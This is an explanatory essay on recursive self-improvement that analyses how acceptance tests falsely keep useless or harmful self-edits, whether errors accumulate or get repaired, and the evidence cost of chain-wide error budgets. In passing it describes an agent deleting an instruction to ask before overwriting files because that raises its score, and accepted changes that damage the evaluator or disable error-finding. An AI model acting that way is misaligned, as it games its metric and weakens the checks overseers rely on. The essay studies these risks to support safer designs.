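# Whether later evaluations repair earlier false acceptances in recursive self-improvement

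## How a self-improving system accepts changes, and how bad ones get through

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself and then uses the changed version to make the next change. The system may change the weights of a neural network, but often it changes the material around a language model instead: its written instructions (the prompt), its tools, its stored notes, or the code that connects these. Researchers call the model and this material together an agent when they work through a task in many steps, acting and reading the results along the way. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, reserve the word "recursive" for systems that also revise the procedure they use to revise themselves. Many experiments don't meet this strict definition, because they let a model edit a prompt but leave the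 procedure unchanged. Whether or not they meet it, all of these systems need a rule for deciding which changes to keep.

No acceptance rule is free of error, so some of the changes a system keeps are useless and some are harmful. Some people think these errors accumulate, because each version inherits the mistakes of the one before, until improvement stops or reverses. Others think a system that keeps testing itself will find its earlier mistakes and can undo them. Which view is right depends a good deal on how the bad changes got through.

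### The loop

In each round, the system reviews its recent failures and drafts a change to itself. The changed version is the *candidate*, and the version now in use is the *incumbent*. An *evaluator* measures both. It consists of the test tasks, the code or judges that score the answers, and the data they rely on. An *acceptance test* then determines from these measurements whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The accepted changes form a *chain*, each building on the version produced by the one before. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. It adds a line to its own instructions requiring tests before submission, tries the new instructions on coding tasks reserved for evaluation, and keeps the line if the change passes.

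The commonest acceptance test is to keep whatever scores better. In the notation of Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the measured gain of a candidate c over an incumbent s on n tasks is

measured gain = (1/n) × Σ [r(c, xᵢ) − r(s, xᵢ)],

where r is 1 if a version solves task xᵢ and 0 if it does not. The loop accepts when this number is above zero. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, cancel out, so the verdict rests entirely on the tasks where the two differ.

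The running example is an agent that edits its own instructions and keeps every edit that raises its score on a fixed set of 50 tasks. That number is realistic. Pu and colleagues report that SICA, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, was scored on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults that an agent must repair. Its score rose from 17 to 53 percent over 15 self-edits.

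### Why tests replaced proofs

The first rigorous design for a self-improving machine accepted changes based on proofs rather than test scores. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after its internal proof searcher has proved that making the rewrite now brings higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so the proof also has to show that the machine would not do better by waiting. If its axioms are true, such a machine never makes a rewrite that lowers its expected utility. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must also ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, whether because the axioms are too weak or because time and storage run out.

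In practice, that leaves almost no changes to accept. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove whether a change to a working AI system will help. Their example is a tool for running tests, which may help the agent in one setup and confuse it in another. Their system therefore rewrites a coding agent's code and runs each new version on a benchmark. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists other systems that descend from the same idea, including the Gödel Agent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

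Full benchmarks are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues test in stages. On SWE-bench, they first test each new agent on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, then on 50 more, and only the top scorers go on to 200. They acknowledge that the scores are noisy. They also keep an archive of many versions instead of a single current one, and agents with higher scores are more likely to become the parent of the next agent. With an archive or a single version, the system accepts changes based on benchmark results instead of proofs. It can therefore adopt improvements that nobody could prove, but it can also adopt changes that don't improve it.

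### What counts as a false acceptance

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, make the error exact. Let Z be a task drawn at random from a declared distribution of tasks, and let r(s, Z) be the score of version s on it, between 0 and 1. The true utility of s is its expected score,

U(s) = E[r(s, Z)],

and the true effect of a candidate c against an incumbent s is

μ = U(c) − U(s).

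A *false acceptance* occurs when the loop adopts a candidate with μ ≤ 0. Once the two versions exist, μ has a definite value, but nobody observes it. The loop has only the measured gain, which is an estimate of μ from a finite sample.

The definition covers both useless changes (μ = 0) and harmful ones (μ < 0), and the share of each varies widely. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) let small open language models edit their own prompts for school arithmetic, kept any edit that raised the score on 40 problems, and checked the accepted edits on 120 fresh ones. In one setup, Shawn planted a bad instruction whose removal was a large, real gain. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 42 percent of the accepted edits were false acceptances and 33 percent were harmful, compared with 30 and 10 percent for the model with 3 billion.

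In a second setup, there was no large gain to find, and the models sampled their answers at random, as deployed agents do. They accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100 percent were false. A model can evidently accept many false edits without losing accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model accepted about 13, all false by the audit, and finished with the same accuracy it started with, while the weakest model, with half a billion parameters, lost 4.9 points. These figures are averages over three runs, and the labels on single edits are rough because 120 problems are too few to distinguish a very small gain from none.

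Results from Wu and colleagues also suggest that the number of false acceptances alone is a poor measure of damage. In simulated chains, they compared a test at a constant strictness with one that holds the whole chain to a fixed error budget. The budgeted test reduced the share of chains containing any false acceptance from between 3 and 4 percent to about 0.2 percent, but at least 98.7 percent of that reduction came from chains whose only errors were useless changes. In a different workload, the system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method and kept any change that passed a quick screening on eight tasks. At one accuracy setting, 76.5 percent of the chains contained a false acceptance, and every one of those chains included a harmful change.

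### Luck on fifty tasks

An unchanged agent's score varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not help. The standard deviation between runs was still 1.0 to 1.8 points, because the hardware and the software around the model also introduce randomness.

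If a standard deviation of 1.5 points is typical, the running example, with a tenth of the tasks, would have one √10 times as large. That is 4.7 points, or about 2.4 tasks out of 50. The spread would be roughly the same if 22 of the 50 tasks were coin tosses and the other 28 always came out the same way.

Now suppose the agent adds a line to its instructions that has no effect, such as "work with care". The incumbent solved 25 tasks, which were the 14 it always solves and 11 of the 22 it solves half the time. The candidate solves the same 14 and again has an even chance on each of the other 22. If it happens to solve 14 of those, it scores 28, three more than the incumbent.

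Luck alone often produces a result like this. The incumbent's score also depends on luck, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 tasks. Under a normal approximation, a useless edit gains at least three tasks in about 23 percent of trials and at least one task in 44 percent. Since the rule accepts any gain, it lets through nearly half of all useless edits, and the accepted ones have an average recorded gain of three tasks.

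By the same arithmetic, the rule is poor at separating harmful edits from helpful ones. An edit that truly loses one task in 50 passes about 33 percent of the time, and one that gains a task passes about 56 percent of the time. Because these rates are so close, the mix of edits the agent keeps depends mostly on the mix it proposes. Hu and Tang scored every rewrite that Qwen models made of their own instructions on 600 separate items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current version. At these pass rates, if one edit in five gains a task and the other four each lose one, about 70 percent of the edits that pass are harmful.

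### Picking the best of several

Most loops make things worse by drafting several candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. The highest score belongs partly to the best candidate and partly to the luckiest. Statisticians call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse, and for a fresh set of tasks Hu and Tang give its expected size as

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and h² is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates. The factor κ is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The curse nearly vanishes when the real differences are large, because h² is then near 1, but if the candidates are all equally useless, h² is 0 and the winner's lead is entirely luck.

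In the running example, σ is then 2.4 tasks. The best of four useless edits overstates its gain by about 2.5 tasks on average, and the best of sixteen by more than four. The chance of showing a gain of at least three tasks rises from 23 percent for a single edit to about 49 percent for the best of four.

Real loops have shown inflation of about this size. In a study that Hu and Tang preregistered, loops that reused the same 16 test items finished with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, its measured gains with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two text-sorting tasks, while its held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

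An inflated score doesn't always mean a false acceptance, though. On one of Hu and Tang's tasks, the smaller model's 16-item loops still gained 13.7 points of true accuracy, which was less than the reported gain. Hu and Tang make no claims about recursive self-improvement, since their loops only edit instructions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a closer comparison to the running example. Its score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on 50 tasks selected from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark, the scores were 14.2 and 30.7 percent, a gain almost a third smaller. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier in general, and the drop looks like what one would expect after choosing the best agent by its score on so few tasks. However, this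 is one run, and the best agent may also have become specialized to those tasks.

### Faults that more tasks do not cure

A larger sample reduces noise, and with it the winner's curse, but it doesn't correct for test tasks that differ from real use. If the 50 tasks are all short, an edit that makes the agent hasty can produce a real gain in the score on every repetition and still lower success on the long tasks that users bring. As Shawn notes, even a strict acceptance test cannot certify an improvement that its tasks do not cover.

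*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes agents that write lessons from each task into a text memory and consult it later. When only the order of the tasks was shuffled, their performance fell by 4.5 percent instead of rising by the expected 1.5 percent. Some gains do transfer to new conditions, although the selection score doesn't show which ones will. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which played no part in its selection, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent.

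The objective may also be wrong. Suppose the 50 tasks reward only a correct final answer, and the agent deletes an instruction to ask before overwriting a file. Its score goes up, and would go up on any number of similar tasks. This is not a false acceptance by the definition above, because μ is positive for the declared utility, but that utility leaves out something people care about. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop working on such a benchmark could amplify the misalignment over successive generations, and Wu and colleagues concede that no accounting of error probabilities repairs a misspecified objective. Faulty judges cause a similar problem. Pu and colleagues include a case in which model-written code reviews grew more favorable while the code got worse. An accepted change can even damage the evaluator that will judge the next one.

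The useless line is now part of the incumbent agent's instructions, and every later edit will build on them. The log records a gain of three tasks, and the next candidate has to beat a score of 28.

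## The argument that accumulated errors limit the length of the chain

One useless line in an agent's instructions does little harm, but the argument for a limit concerns an agent that makes hundreds or thousands of changes, each with some chance of being a mistake.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists accumulated errors among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement. He argues that bugs that don't hurt performance are hard to detect, so they "may accumulate from generation to generation building on each other until a critical mass" makes the system malfunction, misjudge its successors or break down altogether. He compares them to mutations in living things, but natural selection removes many harmful mutations, so the comparison also suggests that errors can be removed. *When AI Builds Itself*, a 2026 post on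 a personal engineering blog, calls recursion "an error amplifier" and predicts that "the properties hardest to measure are the first to go". Neither source states the argument in a form that can be checked, but doing so isn't hard.

### The premises and the formula

The argument needs four premises:

1. Every accepted change carries at least some minimum probability, e, of being a false acceptance.
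2. An accepted error stays in the system.
3. One such error, or a small number of them, is enough to stop or reverse progress.
4. The minimum risk does not fall as the system improves.

Let eₖ be the probability that the k-th accepted change is an error, given that all the earlier ones were good. The probability of n accepted changes without an error is then

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ) ≤ (1 − e)ⁿ,

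because no factor is larger than 1 − e. The errors need not be independent of one another. It is enough that the next change carries a risk of at least e even after a perfect record.

For any e above zero, the chance of an error-free chain, (1 − e)ⁿ, approaches zero as the number of changes n grows. At e = 1 percent, the chance falls below one half after 69 changes. It is 37 percent after 100 changes and 0.7 percent after 500. The chance reaches one half after about 0.69/e changes, which is 7 changes when e is 10 percent and 693 when e is 0.1 percent. A chain of a billion changes has an even chance of containing no error only if e is about seven in ten billion.

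Nobody could confirm a rate that low by auditing accepted changes. If a perfect audit of N changes finds no errors, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the error rate e is about 3/N, so showing that e is below even 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 audited changes with no errors.

The loops described so far have error rates much higher than 1 percent. In Shawn's first experiment, 30 to 42 percent of accepted edits were false. At 30 percent, the chance of an error-free chain falls below one half after two changes. There is therefore little doubt that self-improving systems accept errors. The dispute is about what effect those errors have later and whether their rate can fall.

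### A theorem about agents that modify themselves

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) offers the closest thing to a formal proof of decline. At every step, the agent chooses an action and the policy, or decision rule, that it will follow at the next step. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The reward per step is at most 1, so the agent can never expect a total discounted reward above 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues call the agent an ε-optimizer if the expected discounted reward from its choice is at most ε below that of the best choice available.

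A perfect optimizer, with ε = 0, loses nothing by being able to modify itself. For an imperfect one, Tětek and colleagues prove that the loss in expected future reward, as seen from step t, can grow to nearly

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

This follows from the discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1, so a plan that looks almost optimal at the start may include a very large loss later. With γ = 0.99, the agent can expect a value of at most 100. If it starts within 1 of the optimal value, it could in the worst case be losing all the attainable value by about step 460.

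In Tětek and colleagues' model, the decline doesn't occur when the agent optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge. If its utility function is off by at most ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, however often it modifies itself. Similar constant limits hold for agents with wrong beliefs about the world or a wrong discount factor.

This theorem supports the argument for a limit less strongly than its exponential suggests. Its ε is the size of a loss, whereas e is the probability of a false acceptance, so the theorem doesn't imply (1 − e)ⁿ. It describes a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will perform this badly. The loss grows because the agent cares little about distant steps, not because a series of tests goes wrong by chance.

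They also assume that no human operator can correct the agent. Part of their theorem suggests that this assumption matters, because wherever the original policy is still within ε of the best, restoring it loses at most ε and may recover far more.

### Whether the risk stays above a minimum

The chain need not fail if the risk falls fast enough. Wu and colleagues point out that a nonzero error rate at every test doesn't make an eventual error certain, because the rates may add up to a finite total. *Survival Strategies* (2008) treats the same problem for survival over an endless run of years. In one formula, the probability of surviving year t is p^(b^(t−1)), where p is the probability for the first year and b is at least 0 and less than 1. The product over all years is p^(1/(1−b)), which is above zero for any positive p.

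If p = 0.99 and b = 0.9 in a chain of changes, the risk of accepting an error starts at 1 percent and shrinks by about a tenth with each change. The chance of never accepting an error is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent. To keep that chance above one half however long the chain gets, the risk has to shrink by about 1.5 percent with each change.

Even a slower decline may be enough in practice. If the k-th change has a 1/k percent risk of error, the risks add up without limit and an error is eventually certain. But after a billion changes, the chance that no error has occurred is still 81 percent. A proof that every chain eventually fails may therefore matter little for any chain that someone will actually run.

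The risk is harder to predict in a real system, because an agent that improves may also get better at testing. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, an online post about how to start a safe chain of self-improvement, relies on something like this. It proposes that a human-level agent make only "tens" of significant improvements, and that the resulting agent then devise a more reliable way to approve further ones. At a risk of 1 percent per change, 30 changes have a 74 percent chance of containing no error. A short first chain is a sensible way to limit accumulated errors, provided the new method of approval is more reliable.

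There are also reasons to expect the risk to rise. Yampolskiy notes that testing for intelligence above the tester's own level is an unsolved problem. Improvements also become harder to find, as they did after the first rewrite in Hu and Tang's experiments. When fewer candidates are good, bad ones make up a larger share of those that pass an equally strict test.

Proof would reduce the risk to zero, but it is difficult even in theory. *Tiling Agents*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that build successors sharing their own axioms. The original agent can trust a successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks the general form of this proof. As *When AI Builds Itself* explains, a sufficiently strong and consistent system can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the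 system can prove it. An agent therefore can't approve in advance everything a successor might prove within the same system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in 2013, and later work found partial solutions. These concern formal logic, and people disagree about how much they matter for neural networks.

An average risk can hide large differences between systems. Suppose half of all systems have an acceptance procedure that never errs, and the other half have one that errs 2 percent of the time. The average risk for a first change is 1 percent, and the simple formula predicts that 50 percent of systems will still be free of errors after 69 changes. The actual share is 62 percent, and it never falls below half however many changes follow. Four in five of the systems that are error-free after 69 changes have the procedure that never errs, so a clean record is good evidence of a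 low risk, though it takes a reliable audit to establish that the record is clean.

### How much harm one error does

Progress is the sum of gains and losses, so a chain can rise even when it is almost certain to contain errors. Suppose 90 percent of accepted changes gain one point and the other 10 percent lose two. The average gain per change is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points,

so 100 changes gain 70 points on average. The chance that none of the 100 is an error is about 0.003 percent. The chain would finish below its starting point only if at least 34 of the changes were errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

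At this error rate, the chain improves on average as long as the average loss is less than nine times the average gain. These figures are invented, but some real errors are mild, such as the false edits that did not reduce the accuracy of one of Shawn's models.

Not every temporary loss needs to be prevented. Yampolskiy notes that there may be no way to guarantee that a system never gets worse as it improves itself, because its design may sit on a local peak, where every small change lowers performance and better designs are reachable only through worse ones.

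A chain can also decline without any single large error. In the earlier example, where about 70 percent of the accepted edits lose a task and the rest gain one, the agent loses an average of about 0.4 tasks per accepted edit. The agent can expect to get worse from the first few edits because the proposals are poor and the test is weak, not because a long chain eventually had bad luck.

The average becomes misleading when a single error can end the chain. Suppose each change in the first example also has a 0.1 percent chance of permanently ruining the system and erasing all its gains. Surviving chains still gain 0.7 points per change, but more than half of all chains have failed after 693 changes. The average over all chains, counting failed ones as zero, peaks at about 257 points near the thousandth change, when 63 percent have failed, and then falls. The compounding formula therefore holds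 for ruinous errors, with e as the probability of ruin.

A coding agent that loses the ability to edit code is one example of ruin, at least if nobody has kept an older version. The first stage of testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine guards against this.

People disagree about how common such errors are. In a discussion of the online post *Another take on agent foundations*, one participant expects typical bugs to resemble a missing minus sign in a term that is usually small. Such a bug makes learning less efficient, so people notice it and hopefully correct it. The participant cites a real bug that gave OpenAI's game-playing bots a negative reward for reaching level 25. The person replying asks whether the same holds for changes to how a system carries out or evaluates its own modifications. The objection is fair, because people notice inefficient learning by measuring it, and such changes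 can make the measurement unreliable.

Yampolskiy's critical mass describes a system that can survive some errors but fails once enough accumulate. If each accepted change has a 1 percent chance of adding an error, a system that fails after one error has a 50 percent chance of failing within about 69 changes. If it takes ten errors to bring the system down, that number rises to about 970. Tolerating more errors delays failure but doesn't prevent it if the errors are never repaired.

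### Whether errors stay in the system

Wu and colleagues have weakened their claim that errors are permanent. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, treated accepted changes as irreversible commits. A single harmful commit could permanently degrade performance, and a system could silently accumulate regressions. In the 2026 revision, they write that the consequences of a bad change "do not imply that every update is physically irreversible". A team can often restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), but it may not recover the resources it has used or the opportunities it would have had on another path.

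The revision is still meant to limit the probability that a chain contains any false acceptance, and its mathematical guarantee holds whether or not anyone can undo one. But it no longer includes the reason for treating every false acceptance as lasting damage. An error that someone finds and reverses after ten rounds does harm, possibly serious harm, but the chain continues after the reversal.

Some processes do carry every error forward. *When AI Builds Itself* includes a simulation of a model trained on its own output. The program draws 60 numbers from a bell curve, estimates the curve's average and spread from them, draws 60 new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeats. With the estimator it uses, the variance shrinks on average to 59/60 of its previous value in each round, so about half is left after 40 rounds. This is the formula (1 − e)ⁿ with e = 1/60, but here it gives the average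 fraction of the variance that remains instead of a probability.

The decline continues because no new information about the original curve enters the process. According to the same post, mixing in real data every round maintains the variance, although a share of about 10 percent only slows the collapse. A self-improving agent with an acceptance test is in a better position because each candidate is tested on tasks from outside the agent. Those tasks can expose any mistake they cover, old or new.

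In the running example, the agent could delete the useless line about working with care, but the line stays because its recorded gain gives nobody a reason to look at it again. Whether an error persists therefore depends on whether anyone notices it as well as whether anyone can undo it.

### The formula with repair

The argument can survive the loss of the premise that errors always stay. Let u be the *unrepaired share*, the fraction of false acceptances that no later evaluation finds and removes. An accepted change leaves a permanent error with probability e × u, so the probability that a chain of n changes contains no permanent error is

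(1 − eu)ⁿ.

Suppose the chance of falsely accepting a harmful change (e) is 1 percent per change, and later evaluations fail to repair 5 percent of these errors (u). The risk of a permanent error is then 0.05 percent per change. The chance of at least one permanent error reaches 50 percent after about 1,386 changes, compared with 69 if no errors are repaired. If u is 50 percent, it reaches that level after 139 changes. If u is zero, this formula gives no limit. If u is 5 percent and the system fails only after ten permanent errors, the chance of failure reaches 50 percent after about 19,000 changes.

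This calculation is illustrative. The 5 percent is assumed rather than measured, and the formula makes other assumptions that real systems may not satisfy. Like the original argument, it assumes that one permanent error is enough to cause failure. It also assumes that every repair is complete, although later changes may depend on the error, and that repairs neither introduce new errors nor discard good changes. Later evaluations are noisy too, so they can reject improvements as well as detect mistakes.

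The formula also ignores the harm that errors do before they are repaired. If repairs come on average 20 changes after the error, a system with e = 1 percent and u = 5 percent carries about 0.2 repairable errors at any time. That number doesn't grow with the length of the chain, so these errors keep the system somewhat below its best but don't make it steadily worse. A ruinous error, though, may do its damage before 20 changes have passed.

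The most doubtful assumption is that u stays the same throughout the chain. Suppose u is 5 percent for the first 500 changes, and then an accepted change disables whatever was finding the errors, so that u becomes 100 percent. Leaving that change aside, the chance that the chain contains no permanent error is 78 percent at that point. It then halves every 69 changes, the same rate as if errors were never repaired.

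Different kinds of error also have different values of u, and the average can hide the ones that matter. Suppose 0.9 percent of accepted changes contain ordinary errors, of which later tests miss only 1 percent, while another 0.1 percent contain errors that no later test can find. The risk of a permanent error per change is

0.9% × 0.01 + 0.1% × 1 = 0.109%,

which puts the halfway point at 636 changes. Ordinary errors are nine times as common, but the undetectable ones account for 92 percent of the permanent risk. Finding every last ordinary error would move the halfway point only from 636 to 693.

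## Preventing errors instead of repairing them: a fixed error budget and what it costs

If no later test can find an error, the only protection is not to accept it in the first place. An acceptance test can't catch faults that its tasks don't cover, but it can limit the errors accepted by luck, such as the useless line about working with care, across a chain of any length.

### A total risk that stays fixed

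The method is an *error budget*, a total probability of false acceptance that the designer shares out over all the tests the system will ever run. Wu and colleagues call a system of this kind a Statistical Gödel Machine, after Schmidhuber's proof-based design. Let d be the budget, and let αₖ be the level of the k-th test. The level is the highest probability with which the test may pass a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, whatever happened earlier in the chain. If the levels add up to at most d, then

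P(the chain ever contains a false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ d.

The probability of a false acceptance at the k-th test is at most αₖ, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This inequality, the union bound, also holds for dependent events, so it applies even though each candidate depends on the results of earlier tests.

One suitable schedule is

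αₖ = d / (k(k + 1)).

Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n levels add up to d × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always less than d. With a budget of d = 5 percent, the first test has a level of 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth about 0.045 percent.

The theorem shows that a nonzero risk at every step doesn't have to end in failure. Every test on this schedule can produce a false acceptance, but the designer makes the risk fall fast enough that the chain has at least a 95 percent chance of containing none, however many tests are run. The guarantee holds even if every candidate is useless.

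If the objective also stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − d, every accepted change is a true improvement and the system's true utility never falls. A system that rejects every change also satisfies this guarantee.

### What it takes to pass

One way to limit a test's probability of a false acceptance to α is to treat the test as a series of bets. In Shawn's version, the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same tasks, and the test starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by half on each task that only the candidate solves, shrinks by half on each task that only the incumbent solves, and otherwise stays the same. The test accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. When α is 5 percent, the stake has to reach 20, which takes at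 least eight tasks that only the candidate solves.

The useless line in the running example would fail this test. Two versions that differ only by luck on 22 coin-toss tasks typically disagree on about 11 of them, so a three-task lead means seven wins and four losses. The final stake is 1.5⁷ × 0.5⁴, or about 1.07. Even if all seven wins came first, the stake would peak at about 17.

Shawn tests every candidate at the same 5 percent level, so the expected number of false acceptances can still grow with the number of useless candidates. With the schedule above, the stake would have to reach 40 in the first test, which takes at least 10 wins, and 2,200 in the tenth, which takes at least 19.

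### The conditions

The theorem holds only if the evidence is fresh, which means the designer has to freeze the candidate, the scoring rule and the level before anyone sees the test results. An agent that studies its failures on 50 tasks, edits itself and reuses those same results fails this condition. Wu and colleagues show that new random draws from a fixed pool of tasks are enough, but only for a claim about that pool, since an agent can learn the pool without getting better at anything else.

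Every test the system starts uses part of the error budget, even if the test rejects the candidate or is interrupted. If a restart resets the test count to one, the system uses the same budget twice.

The guarantee that utility never falls holds only if the objective stays fixed. If the objective changes between tests, the system may get worse by its original objective even though each accepted modification was an improvement by the objective used to test it.

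Finally, accepted changes must not be able to alter the evaluator, access to test data, the test code or the record of how much of the error budget the system has used. Wu and colleagues put all of these in a protected layer, and changing that layer requires a separate argument. The system may still rewrite its model, training procedure and task code. Because the theorem assumes that the evaluator does not change, it gives no protection against changes to it.

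### The price in evidence

A stricter test rejects more good candidates along with the bad ones. A test's *power* is the probability that it passes a real improvement, and Wu and colleagues calculated how power falls as the chain goes on. In their model, each observation is a win or a loss for the candidate, the candidate's true win rate is 55 percent, and the test may use at most 512 observations. At a constant level of 5 percent, their test passes this candidate 28.7 percent of the time. It passes the candidate 4.6 percent of the time at the level scheduled for the tenth test, and 1.0 percent of the time at the level scheduled for the fortieth.

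Some of this weakness comes from their test, which bets a fixed fraction suited to larger gains. With 512 observations, the best possible test would have 73.3 percent power at the 5 percent level but only 14.6 percent at the tenth test's level, so a better test could not make up for the lack of data.

More data can. Suppose the agent in the running example could draw as many fresh tasks as it liked, with the same share of coin tosses. A normal approximation gives the number of tasks on which both versions must run for a true improvement to have an 80 percent chance of passing:

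| Test in the chain | Level (5 percent budget) | Tasks needed for a gain of 1 in 50 | Tasks needed for a gain of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 40 | 4,300 | 17,000 |
| 10th | 1 in 2,200 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| 500th | 1 in 5 million | 19,000 | 77,000 |
| 1,000,000th | 1 in 20 trillion | 38,000 | 151,000 |

Even the first test needs far more than 50 tasks. That number grows slowly with the length of the chain, and the millionth test needs only about nine times as many tasks as the first. The size of the gain matters more, because halving it quadruples the number of tasks needed.

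An agent that solves half its tasks can improve its success rate by two percentage points at most 25 times. A long series of real improvements on a fixed objective must therefore consist mostly of small ones, which take the most evaluation to confirm.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a chain on a budget will, with probability 1, eventually stop accepting changes if three conditions hold. The levels αₖ must sum to at most a finite budget d. There must be a fixed number C such that no possible test record is more than C times as likely with the real candidate as with one that has no effect. The test at step k must also accept the no-effect candidate with probability at most αₖ. It then accepts the real candidate with probability at most C × αₖ, so the expected number of acceptances over the endless chain is at most C × d, which is finite.

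Capping each test at N win-or-loss observations meets the condition on C, with C = 2ᴺ. For 512 observations, the bound on acceptances has 153 digits, which is too large to predict when a real system would stop. The bound does not apply if the amount of data per test can grow without limit. Wu and colleagues do not claim that every system with a lifetime error budget must stagnate, and they credit earlier work on approving updates to medical software with identifying the loss of statistical power.

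In some settings, confirming a candidate takes far less time than searching for one. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested a candidate on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 labeled images. It scored 11.9 points above the incumbent and passed. The next candidate, trained from the accepted one, had scored 0.4 points higher on development images but scored 0.02 points lower in the test, so the system kept the incumbent. Each test took about half a minute, compared with 70 minutes to train each round's three alternatives. Two tests are too few to measure an error rate.

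### What the prevented errors would have cost

Whether the evidence is worth collecting depends on how much harm the errors do. The numerical integration experiment from the first section can help show this because Wu and colleagues knew the true value of every setting. The system chose among seven settings for how finely to divide an interval when estimating 36 integrals. Its utility was the share of integrals it estimated to within a given tolerance. The researchers ran 2,000 chains of 40 rounds, in which each proposal moved the setting one or two places up or down.

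At the looser of two tolerances, the chains that relied on quick screening still finished with an average utility of 75.82 percent, although 76.5 percent of them had accepted a harmful change. The chains with an error budget made no observed errors and finished at 77.66 percent, but they used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A system that never changed would have stayed at 47.22 percent, so the quick-screening chains achieved 94 percent of the budgeted chains' gain.

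The likely reason is that later proposals could reverse a bad move, so the loop repaired many of its errors without searching for them. Every setting remained within reach, and after a step in the wrong direction, a step back looked like an improvement.

The budget itself had no measurable benefit in this experiment. A third group of chains tested each candidate at a constant 5 percent level and also made no observed errors. It finished at 77.68 percent with slightly fewer evaluations than the budgeted group. At the tighter tolerance, even the chains with only quick screening made no errors, and all three groups finished level.

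In Wu and colleagues' synthetic chains, the error budget lowered final utility. Each candidate produced a large gain, a gain of 0.05, no change or a loss of 0.10, and tests could use up to 512 noisy observations. When the large gain was 0.25, chains with the budget accepted an average of 5.03 beneficial changes, compared with 5.36 for chains tested at a constant level, and used about 20 percent more evidence. When the large gain was 0.10, they accepted 0.32 instead of 1.30 and finished with about a quarter of the utility of the constant-level chains.

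The budget prevented little harm because nearly all the errors it avoided were useless changes. The constant-level test accepted at most one harmful change in 2,000 chains, a direct loss of about 0.00005 per chain. Avoiding that loss lowered the budgeted chains' final utility by about 0.09 in the settings with small gains. This is a bad trade, even though part of the reduction comes from the test's poorly suited bets.

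Experiments with language-model agents show a similar pattern. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared five acceptance rules on three question-answering and programming benchmarks, using two models and 30 rounds per run. The rule that accepted any change with a higher score gained an average of 23.6 points across the six combinations of benchmark and model, even though 45.6 percent of its acceptances were false. One test with an error budget for the whole chain accepted nothing in any run, and another accepted three changes in total.

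The size of the data set largely explains this. Gao and colleagues had 200 validation examples. If the simplest fixed-sample test in Wu and colleagues' paper used all 200 and followed the schedule above, it would require a measured gain of 19 points in the first test and 28 points in the tenth.

Gao and colleagues propose limiting the expected share of bad changes among the accepted ones, rather than the chance of ever accepting one. Each acceptance then allows a somewhat less strict test. Their rule gained 24.8 points on average with 2.8 percent false acceptances, and the average largest fall from an earlier peak was 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 points for the simple rule. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With their settings, it allows up to 30 percent of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more, and it depends on an assumed correction for reusing the validation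 examples. Wu and colleagues warn that small losses can accumulate when a test tolerates them.

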